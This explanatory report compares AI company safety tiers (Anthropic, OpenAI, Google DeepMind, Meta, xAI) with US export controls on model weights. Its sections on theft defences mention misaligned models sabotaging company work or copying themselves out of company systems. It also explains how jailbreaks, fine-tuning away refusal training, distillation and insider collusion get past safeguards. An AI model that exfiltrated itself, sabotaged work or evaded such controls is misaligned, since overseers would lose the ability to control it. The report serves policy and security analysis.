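# Restricting access to the weights of the most capable AI models: company safety tiers and export controls compared

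## What are model weights, and why restrict access to them?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude, converts a user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve those predictions. The trained weights encode what the model has learned to do, such as translating a letter or finding a flaw in a program.

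AI companies and governments now both try to limit who can obtain model weights. Companies including Anthropic, the US developer of Claude, promise to guard their models' weights more tightly as the models become more dangerous. Governments, especially that of the United States, have tried to bring weights under export control, the laws governing which goods and knowledge may leave a country and on what terms.

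To use a model's weights, a holder also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the design that determines how its layers fit together, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND. The architecture is hard to keep secret because many employees have to know it, an engineer can memorise it, and an outsider may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. Computing power costs money, but running a model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to run a model over about 750 words. Both models are now old and prices have changed, but the gap explains why weights are worth stealing, because a thief avoids the cost of training.

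A Canadian engineer who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States might work at an AI laboratory in California. She could copy the weights of the laboratory's best model to a laptop and fly home to Toronto. She could also open the weights file at her desk in California. Or, while visiting her family in Toronto, she could type a question to the model through the company's website, as any customer might.

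Someone who takes a copy of a model's weights out of the laboratory can run the model without ever needing the laboratory again. She would need a large drive, since the weights of the most capable models run to terabytes, and far more computing power than a laptop has, but she could rent that power. The laboratory might not notice, because copying leaves the original in place, and it could not undo the theft, because every copy can be copied again. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), makes this point about public downloads: there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". By 2024 RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time had leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the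 French company Mistral in January 2024. A developer can still switch off a model that stays on its own servers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign users of two models, and the company switched both off for everyone within hours.

### How a capability spreads

More people can gain a dangerous capability through publication or theft of a model's weights, hosted access, or distillation. Restricting access to the weights affects some of these routes more than others.

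The simplest way for weights to leave a developer's control is for the developer to publish them online for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. There are good reasons to do this. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) credits open-weight models with enabling research and giving more people access to powerful tools, but it also warns that nobody can recall a released model. Any restriction on publication has to apply beforehand because, as RAND observes, securing particular copies has no value once the weights are public.

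Restricting access to weights helps most against theft, which includes the engineer's flight if she had no permission. The size of the file helps the defender, because terabytes take time to move and a large transfer is easier to notice. Most work with a model requires only its answers, so a laboratory can let many employees use the weights while very few can read or copy the whole file. The methods behind the model are much harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that know-how sits in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and can leak through a chat at a conference. They also report that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance roughly every eight months. A rival who learns the methods must still pay for a training run, but even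 perfect security for the weights would not prevent that run.

With hosted access, the provider runs the model on its servers and customers use it over the internet, so the weights never leave those servers. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) notes that the leading US laboratories have traditionally sold their models this way. An engineer in Toronto can send a question to the server and get an answer back. She may learn something dangerous from the answer, but a rule about who may hold the weights doesn't affect her. To keep her out, the company or the state has to restrict use of the running model, which is a different measure with different trade-offs. One version is trusted access, under which only vetted users get a model, or get it with fewer safeguards.

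Distillation transfers some of a model's ability to a second model without anyone obtaining the first model's weights. Someone sends the hosted model many questions, collects the answers and trains the second model on them. Securing the weights therefore doesn't prevent distillation. The provider can only limit who uses the hosted model and how much, and watch for usage patterns that suggest distillation. According to Tech Policy Press, some US officials have floated export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones.

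### What a thief escapes

A developer can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own servers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the ones the company applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Separate models filter requests and answers in real time, blocking a narrow range of harmful material, at first only on biological weapons. Slower checks later search the traffic for anything the filters missed. When someone finds a jailbreak, a way of wording prompts that gets past the safeguards, Anthropic aims to strengthen the filters within days or weeks. It exempts some vetted organisations from the filters but can end an exemption if it suspects misuse.

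None of these checks is in the weights file. If the engineer runs her copy on rented machines in Toronto, no filter screens her prompts and nobody can close her account. This matters to Anthropic because the experts it consulted on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons judged that most of the danger comes from a model's help with long, failure-prone projects that need repeated exchanges, and much less from single facts such as the formula of a nerve agent. A provider that monitors its users has the best chance of catching a long run of suspicious requests, but a thief with her own copy of the model can make such requests for months unobserved.

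Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, so some safeguards are in the weights themselves. Anyone who holds the weights can remove this refusal training by fine-tuning the model, which means briefly training it further on new examples. This takes only a small fraction of the original effort. A 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues, also quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, may explain why it works. They found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. Since refusal training is usually itself fine-tuning, more fine-tuning can undo it. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that its own tests of resistance to misuse may be impossible to pass if the weights are released.

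Researchers have had limited success so far in developing safeguards that still work when an attacker has the weights. One approach, "unlearning", is meant to delete hazardous knowledge from a trained model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that unlearning has tended to obscure the knowledge without removing it, and that training on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods. O'Brien and colleagues instead filter the dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. This is a more promising defence against tampering, but legitimate users who need the knowledge can't get it from the model either.

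The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users of open-weight models have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is with determined users. This is a fair point about published weights, since most people who download them are harmless. It offers little reassurance about theft, because someone who can take a leading model's weights from a guarded server has already shown both skill and motive. It is still uncertain whether a given model can do enough harm to justify guarding its weights, and RAND's analysis excludes models whose weights are not critical to secure.

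### The vocabulary of export control

Disputes over model weights use several terms from export control. A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or otherwise dangerous ones. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls the export of dual-use items through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the department's primary authority for export controls.

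A licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export an item. Whether an exporter needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS classifies items on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). *Part 734* of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which sets their scope, makes nearly everything located in the United States "subject to the EAR", including the engineer's laptop. Only some of those items need a licence, and often only for some destinations.

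In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added an entry to the US export control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of certain "advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", meaning models whose developers keep the weights to themselves. BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it removed the entry, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

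The export regulations generally don't cover published technology and software. BIS counts a file as "published" if its developer posts it on a public website without restricting further distribution. The regulations still cover some published encryption software and files that let a machine tool produce a gun, so the rule can be amended. As it stands, export law may not apply to weights that a company releases to everyone, even though it can apply to weights kept secret.

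Export law can also apply when nothing crosses a border. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which BIS treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Boston College's *Key Definitions* gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples of how release can happen. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons for this purpose.

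Finally, foreign availability means that buyers can get a comparable item from outside the country that imposes the control, which weakens the case for controlling it. If a laboratory in another country offers an equally capable model for download, refusing the engineer a licence hurts her employer without keeping such a model out of Canada.

### What the law would ask about the engineer

Her flight looks like the clearest export of the three acts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* covers taking an item out of the country "in any manner", which includes carrying it on a laptop. It is unclear whether anything on the control list requires a licence to take this file to Canada, now that the entry written for weights is gone. BIS does not count carrying unclassified technology or software abroad as an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it and certain other conditions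 hold. But using a key to release the contents, even to oneself, can require the same permission as exporting them. This leaves open whether a properly encrypted file is exported when she crosses the border or when she unlocks it in Toronto.

When a foreign employee opens a file of weights in California, whether the deemed-export rule applies depends on how the weights are classified. The rule covers technology and source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the form that a computer runs. Weights fit neither description of code well, since nobody wrote them and nobody can read them. It is also unclear whether they count as "technology", or whether seeing the numbers on a screen reveals any technology to the viewer. The answer matters greatly to a laboratory with many foreign staff. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could bar some of the researchers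 needed to fix the problems that prompted it.

When she asks the model a question from Toronto, she doesn't transfer its weights. Rozenshtein thinks it is far from clear that remote use of a model is an export, since export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. But the regulations define technology broadly enough that a particular answer might qualify as technology, for instance if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled tool for cyberattacks. The government could then have grounds to control some of what the model writes without having grounds to control access to it.

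Her employer would classify the same three acts differently. It would treat copying the weights to a laptop as a serious breach whatever her citizenship, let her open the file only if her job required it, and let her question the model through the website unless a filter blocked the request. The company and the state are protecting the same file, but they differ on whom they are protecting it from. How similar are their restrictions in practice, and could one replace the other?

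## Which capabilities lead companies to protect weights more strongly?

AI companies strengthen the protection of a model's weights mainly when the model may be able to help people make biological or chemical weapons, or to automate AI research. A company names dangerous abilities in advance, tests new models for them, and strengthens its defences once it finds that a model has one or can no longer rule that out. The level of ability that calls for stronger protection is a capability threshold, and the safeguards matched to it form a safety tier.

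### The attacker each level assumes

A company's promise to protect weights means little unless it says which attackers it aims to stop. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo and colleagues, sets out a scale of security levels based on the strength of the attackers a system can probably stop. It illustrates attacker strength with a rough team size, budget and length of operation.

| Security level | Attacker it should probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
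|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, typically states, in a standard operation | About 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
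| SL5 | The most capable of those institutions, in a top-priority operation | About 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources |

RAND's scale ranks attackers but does not specify which models need which level of security. To decide, a company has to ask who would gain from stealing the model. A model that helps an amateur make a known nerve agent is most useful to a group without chemists. A state with a weapons programme already has chemists and would gain little, so security that stops criminals may be enough. A model that can do the work of a research laboratory is useful even to the strongest states, which are also the most capable of stealing it. A model that automates AI research can therefore need tighter security than one that helps make a known weapon, although it sounds less dangerous.

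### Anthropic's fixed tiers

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Each of the policy's tiers, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), had one standard for preventing misuse by users and another for preventing theft. The ASL-2 security standard, the baseline, was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped that standard's commitment to protect against distillation, reasoning that ASL-2 models had not yet reached dangerous thresholds.

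Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from 14 May, had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reached the first, CBRN-3, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons. Anthropic required ASL-3 security for such models because they could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage, and defences might not keep up. A model reached the second, CBRN-4, if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, for instance by designing new weapons. Anthropic expected that threshold to require ASL-4.

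Two more thresholds concerned AI research. At AI R&D-4, a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the company required ASL-3 security. At AI R&D-5, a model could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling includes better algorithms as well as more computing power, so this meant a sharp rise in the overall pace of AI development. For this threshold, Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the weights from state-level attackers, and thought it might need more.

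The ASL-3 standard covered criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that attack many targets at once with known techniques. It didn't cover states that single out Anthropic, or roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic excluded these attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that a model at this tier would add little to what they could already do. The list is closest to RAND's SL3, but ASL-3 left out many of the insiders that SL3 includes.

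Version 2.2 had widened that gap. Under the previous version, the only insiders ASL-3 did not have to stop were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version also excluded any employee who had access to systems that process the weights, or who could request temporary access. An engineer who copies a model to her laptop needs such access, so ASL-3 did not have to stop her. Anthropic argued that the main danger at CBRN-3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak that works on almost any request was more likely to cause this than theft, which only a few employees could carry out. It said the danger at AI R&D-4 came mostly from AI systems sabotaging the company's work.

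Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it activated ASL-3, just before it had to meet that standard. The argument about numbers also has a weakness, because one insider who published a stolen copy would give many people an unguarded model, which is the outcome Anthropic feared from a jailbreak.

Still, the old policy required Anthropic to show that a model was safely below a threshold, or else treat it as having crossed. If the company could not put ASL-3 security in place at once, it could use an interim measure, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. Failing that, it promised to delete the weights. It also promised to pause the training of any model as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. The chief executive and a designated officer judged whether the company had met these conditions and shared their decisions with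 the board.

Anthropic never spelled out ASL-4. In Version 2.2, the company planned to describe it in a later update, but it then abandoned this approach.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

The thresholds proved hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models also tend to arrive before such studies finish.

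Research automation was also hard to measure. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out had become increasingly hard and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. It responded by publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

Anthropic had also hoped that a company reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but this had happened less than it expected. California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks, but Anthropic saw little progress at the US federal level, where policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic's uncertainty about whether its own models had crossed a threshold made it harder to convince others to respond.

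The company's other difficulty was meeting the higher tiers. Meeting ASL-3 had been feasible for one company, but Anthropic thought later tiers might be impossible to meet alone. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 in a way that was easy to satisfy, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

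Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the risk to society depends on all the leading developers. If a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

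This argument is more convincing for pauses than for security. A company that pauses loses ground to its rivals, but a company that guards its weights also protects its own investment, so it has a reason to guard them whatever others do. The argument still has some force, because a thief who finds one laboratory well defended can try another with a similar model. RAND's remark about SL5 also supports only part of the retreat. It is a good reason not to promise SL5, but it is no reason to avoid promising SL4, which Anthropic now recommends for the most dangerous models.

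Opinions of the rewrite were mixed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its commitments and had said it might do so if other developers did not make similar ones. It concedes that readers could easily have thought the commitments were irrevocable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow, but warns that other developers may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

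### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still listed as current on the company's website when Anthropic updated the page on 2 December 2026. It contains four thresholds and, like every version since 3.0, lists safeguards for each in two columns. One column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The other lists what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic states that it cannot unconditionally commit to taking those steps alone. The table shows the weight protections in each column.

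| Threshold in version 3.4 | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons: significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections", which include "a number of noteworthy security controls" | "Precautions against opportunistic theft of model weights", such as central control of third-party applications and software updates |
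| Novel chemical or biological weapons: a substitute for scarce world-leading experts | Protections "at least as strong as our ASL-3 protections", covering more kinds of use | "security roughly in line with RAND SL4", depending on the strongest plausible attackers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: systems with the access and ability to carry out serious sabotage | Publish the state of the models, the monitoring and the risk; no specific promise about theft | Restrict and monitor AI systems inside the company; no security level for theft |
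| Automated research: full automation or dramatic acceleration of top research teams' work | "moonshot R&D for security" projects, and central records searched for security threats | "security roughly in line with RAND SL4", plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

The columns are close for non-novel weapons, where Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation continuously but doesn't guarantee it. They differ considerably for novel weapons. ASL-3 was not designed to stop a state that targets Anthropic, while SL4 assumes a state-backed team of about a hundred people. Anthropic promises protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3, so it may well do more, but ASL-3 alone would satisfy the promise. Anthropic doesn't state that it expects to meet the recommendation for novel weapons.

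For automated research, Anthropic promises to fund and complete projects that explore "unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers". These projects may eventually lead to better protection than SL4, but Anthropic could complete them without securing its weights against a state. The company also broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk at this stage, but does not guarantee this.

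The SL4 recommendation also depends on who joins a credible safety regime covering the industry, which does not exist yet, because Anthropic would set the defences against the strongest likely attackers outside it. Developers inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights, so the recommended level could fall if every capable state and company joined.

Anthropic commits to more in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument, along the lines of its industry recommendations, that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument,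 it will match their overall level of risk reduction. Neither condition is likely to hold most of the time, because a company in a close race has competitors near it and can see little of their security.

The definitions have also changed. The old CBRN-4 covered radiological and nuclear weapons, which the new thresholds omit. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold for novel weapons if it significantly helped expert-backed teams towards catastrophes "far beyond" COVID-19. Since May 2026, the test has been whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, for weapons that could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new test requires less potential damage but counts a narrower kind of help. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* in August 2026, considers expert substitution a reasonable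 main scenario but worries about considering only that one. He no longer takes such thresholds literally, and expects a laboratory that crosses one in an apparently harmless way to change the threshold or ignore it.

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. Version 2.2 of its policy listed cyber operations as an ability that needed further study and might call for stronger safeguards, but the table in version 3.4 has no row for them. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd. He understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks the company has to deal with the risk in practice. A model that is very good at finding software flaws could be worth stealing long before it can design a new pathogen.

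### What other developers promise

Anthropic justifies the rewrite by pointing to what other developers do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. Developers revise these documents often, so the descriptions below apply to the versions named.

OpenAI tracks three abilities in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is High in self-improvement if it is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI requires its High security standard for models that reach High in any of the three. If a model became Critical, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified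 what safeguards would be strong enough. It may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change and remains more protective than the rival.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 recommends security in line with SL2 for models that give serious help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 when a model has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. One developer's security does much less good if others with similar models don't match it, so the company offers these levels as recommendations for the field, a position it reached before Anthropic did.

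Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model significantly helped someone carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, Meta would not release it and would limit access to a core research team. If a model uniquely enabled such a scenario, Meta would stop developing it and protect it from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI says in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 that its security is sufficient to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models, and it does not raise security in steps. The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so it has no secret copy to protect after release.

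| Developer and version | Threshold | Protection of weights | Commitment or recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Novel chemical or biological weapons; automated research | ASL-3 or better for weapons and security projects for research; roughly SL4 recommended for both | Company plan for the first part; recommendation for SL4 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement | OpenAI's own High standard | Commitment, which OpenAI may relax if a rival lacks comparable safeguards |
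| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN weapons or cyberattacks; accelerated AI research; automated AI research | SL2; SL3; SL4 | Recommendation |
| Meta, February 2025 | Significant help with a catastrophic scenario, or uniquely enabling one | Very limited access and protection against theft | Commitment, limited by feasibility and commercial practicability for the most dangerous models |
| xAI, August 2025 | No series of thresholds for security | Enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker | The company's description of its own security |
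| DeepSeek | None for its published models | None after release | Not applicable |

The companies disagree about how much protection a dangerous model needs. For models that could help make biological weapons, Google DeepMind recommends a level that RAND designed to stop one professional with $10,000, while Anthropic's ASL-3 is meant to withstand organised crime. The two companies agree on SL4 for fully automated AI research, but neither commits to it unconditionally.

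### The November 2026 finding

Under version 3.4, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and progress seems likely to accelerate further.

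Doubling the rate of AI progress is a demanding standard because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and better algorithms make that power three times as effective, a ninefold gain in all. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, since they also need computing power and time to run experiments. The baseline is the fastest progress that Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

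Anthropic had revised this definition twice since February. Version 3.0 referred to a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified AI progress. Version 3.4 also excluded a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it, leaving the overall pace steady. Anthropic wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admitted that this was difficult to define.

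The company largely judges for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, and outsiders have questioned such judgements. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the evaluation organisation METR, examined Anthropic's February 2026 claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR had access to some unpublished material and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim.

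By August, according to a report on the broker Webull's news feed, Anthropic still said that its models did not meet the threshold, but with less confidence, because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that they no longer registered improvements. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed a more powerful internal model that it did not plan to release. If a model stays internal, its abilities cannot spread through hosted access or distillation by customers, so theft becomes a more important route.

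Anthropic changed its conclusion that autumn in a prospectus, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the versions. In an earlier amendment, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the amendment of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

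The finding matters for weight security because at that point Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 to the industry, though version 3.4 doesn't require Anthropic to reach that level itself. The nearest equivalent in the May 2025 policy, AI R&D-5, required at least ASL-4 security, enough to protect against theft by states. The two thresholds differ, and a finding based on expected progress might not have triggered the older one. But the old policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show otherwise. The rewrite therefore removed a requirement that might soon have applied.

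Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it had launched the security research projects in its plan and set more detailed goals for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also records that in October the company completed a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as its outside testers do. Such a method helps prevent misuse of a hosted model but does not stop anyone from stealing the weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers model weight security in an appendix on monitoring the company's own use of its models, alongside measures for confining them. Anthropic thus treats weight protection as a way to stop a misaligned model from copying itself out of the company's systems, as well as a defence against human thieves.

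At the end of November, Anthropic accepted a delay for safety, though reports differ on what it delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company postponed the release of a new model and limited employees' use of it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks to training. Johnson quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who attributed the delay to misuse filters that were not yet good enough and a need for stronger monitoring and controls. The quoted reasons do not include theft of the weights.

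Anthropic's policy requires a new Risk Report every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. In it, Anthropic must discuss whether it has crossed the thresholds in its industry recommendations and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching standards. For automated research, those standards include security at roughly SL4. Anthropic may redact sensitive details from the public version. But if the report covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and the redactions would prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions, Anthropic must show each section to at least one outside reviewer, with only legally necessary redactions, and ask for a public assessment. It may divide the sections among several reviewers.

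## How are weights protected from theft, and how well does it work?

AI companies protect weights mainly by limiting who can access them, what software can run near them and how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic's defences are the best documented. The company aims to stop most criminals, but says that no leading developer, including itself, can yet stop a capable state that targets it.

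When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it reported adding more than 100 security controls and having 5.2% of its employees in security or closely related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it then expected under its policy. These figures measure effort and give little evidence of how well the controls work. Anthropic described only a few controls in detail. It chose them after listing six broad routes to the weights: employees' devices, suppliers, physical intrusion, cloud systems, expanding limited access into full access, and transferring the data itself.

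### The main barriers at ASL-3

An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires after a limited time. This two-party control mainly defends against stolen accounts, because a thief who takes over one employee's account still needs a colleague's approval. It also prevents the Canadian engineer from copying the weights on her own. It helps less when her request looks legitimate, since the colleague approves a stated reason and cannot know what she will do afterwards, and it fails if the two work together.

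Staff devices run only software that Anthropic has approved in advance, a practice called allowlisting. If an employee opens a malicious attachment, the program inside it should not start. Anthropic claims only that allowlisting and its monitoring software together block "less sophisticated malware". Allowlisting does not protect against flaws in approved programs.

Rules on code changes address tampering with the company's own software, for instance through a compromised supplier. Every change to code repositories that contain weights or security systems needs a cryptographic signature, some changes need extra reviews, and named teams are responsible for the most critical parts. Reviewers still have to judge whether a change is safe, because a signature only shows whose key approved it. In 2025 Anthropic used Claude to help review routine changes. By August 2026 its reviews of proposed changes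 relied on Claude Opus 4.8, and Zvi Mowshowitz infers that humans no longer do most of them. Automated review lets a company check far more code, but if closely related models write and review the code, they may miss the same flaws.

Anthropic also sells Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights sit on machines that other companies own. It requires these partners to have equivalent controls, including multi-factor login, code review by more than one person, separation from other customers' systems, protection against insiders, audit logs and approval before anyone gains access to a deployed model. The security of these copies therefore depends on the partners' compliance.

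In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed ten notable controls, some of which it had barely mentioned the year before. Only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain weights. Cloud rules prevent anyone from saving weights to storage outside the protected area. Staff with powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and the system rejects sensitive operations from an unapproved network location even if the password and key are valid. The engineer could not log in to these systems from her personal laptop, and her work account would be of little use from Toronto.

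### Limiting how fast data can leave

Anthropic limits how much data can leave the systems where the weights are stored, and considers this the most unusual and experimental of the measures. The limit works because weights are far larger than almost everything else that needs to leave those systems.

A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, would fill a one-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. Sending that file would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second. The table covers other sizes.

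| Size of the copy | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 terabytes (half a byte per parameter) | 1.1 hours | 11 hours | 46 days |
| 1 terabyte (one byte per parameter) | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 93 days |
| 3 terabytes | 6.7 hours | 2.8 days | 278 days |

Answers to customers are tiny compared with the weights. At one byte per character, 1 megabit per second is enough for roughly 20,000 words of English every second. A limit that delays a thief for months can therefore still let a server answer many people. The defender also has the whole transfer to notice the theft, and a thief who is cut off halfway has only part of a model.

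Compressing the weights shortens the transfer in proportion. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of a whole one halves the time, and the smaller copy may be slightly less accurate but still useful. A company therefore has to base its limit on the smallest copy worth stealing, which may be much smaller than the file it uses.

The delay helps only if someone notices the transfer. Anthropic said that setting the limits forced it to understand how data left its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. In 2025 it called the limits "preliminary" and expected them to become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult only "over time". In February 2026, it described its weights as "multi-terabyte" but did not publish how fast data could leave its systems. Limits on network traffic also do not prevent someone from carrying a disk out of the building, breaking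 in and running the model on the company's own servers, or distilling the model.

### The attackers outside the standard

ASL-3 does not cover theft by states that target Anthropic, a few groups with similar resources, or insiders who can get access to the systems that process the weights. In 2025, Anthropic said it excluded the states and groups because its model would add little to what they could already do. In February 2026, it gave a different explanation, writing that defending against state attackers and sophisticated insiders would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

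Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, because new computing sites come online with uneven security and models improve faster than defences do. Attackers who can no longer open an account or distil the model also have more reason to steal the weights. Mowshowitz thinks the theft of "Model 2", the stronger internal model that Anthropic disclosed in August, would be extremely bad, and objects that the company still guards it only at the ASL-3 level. xAI's published claim is similarly limited to non-state attackers.

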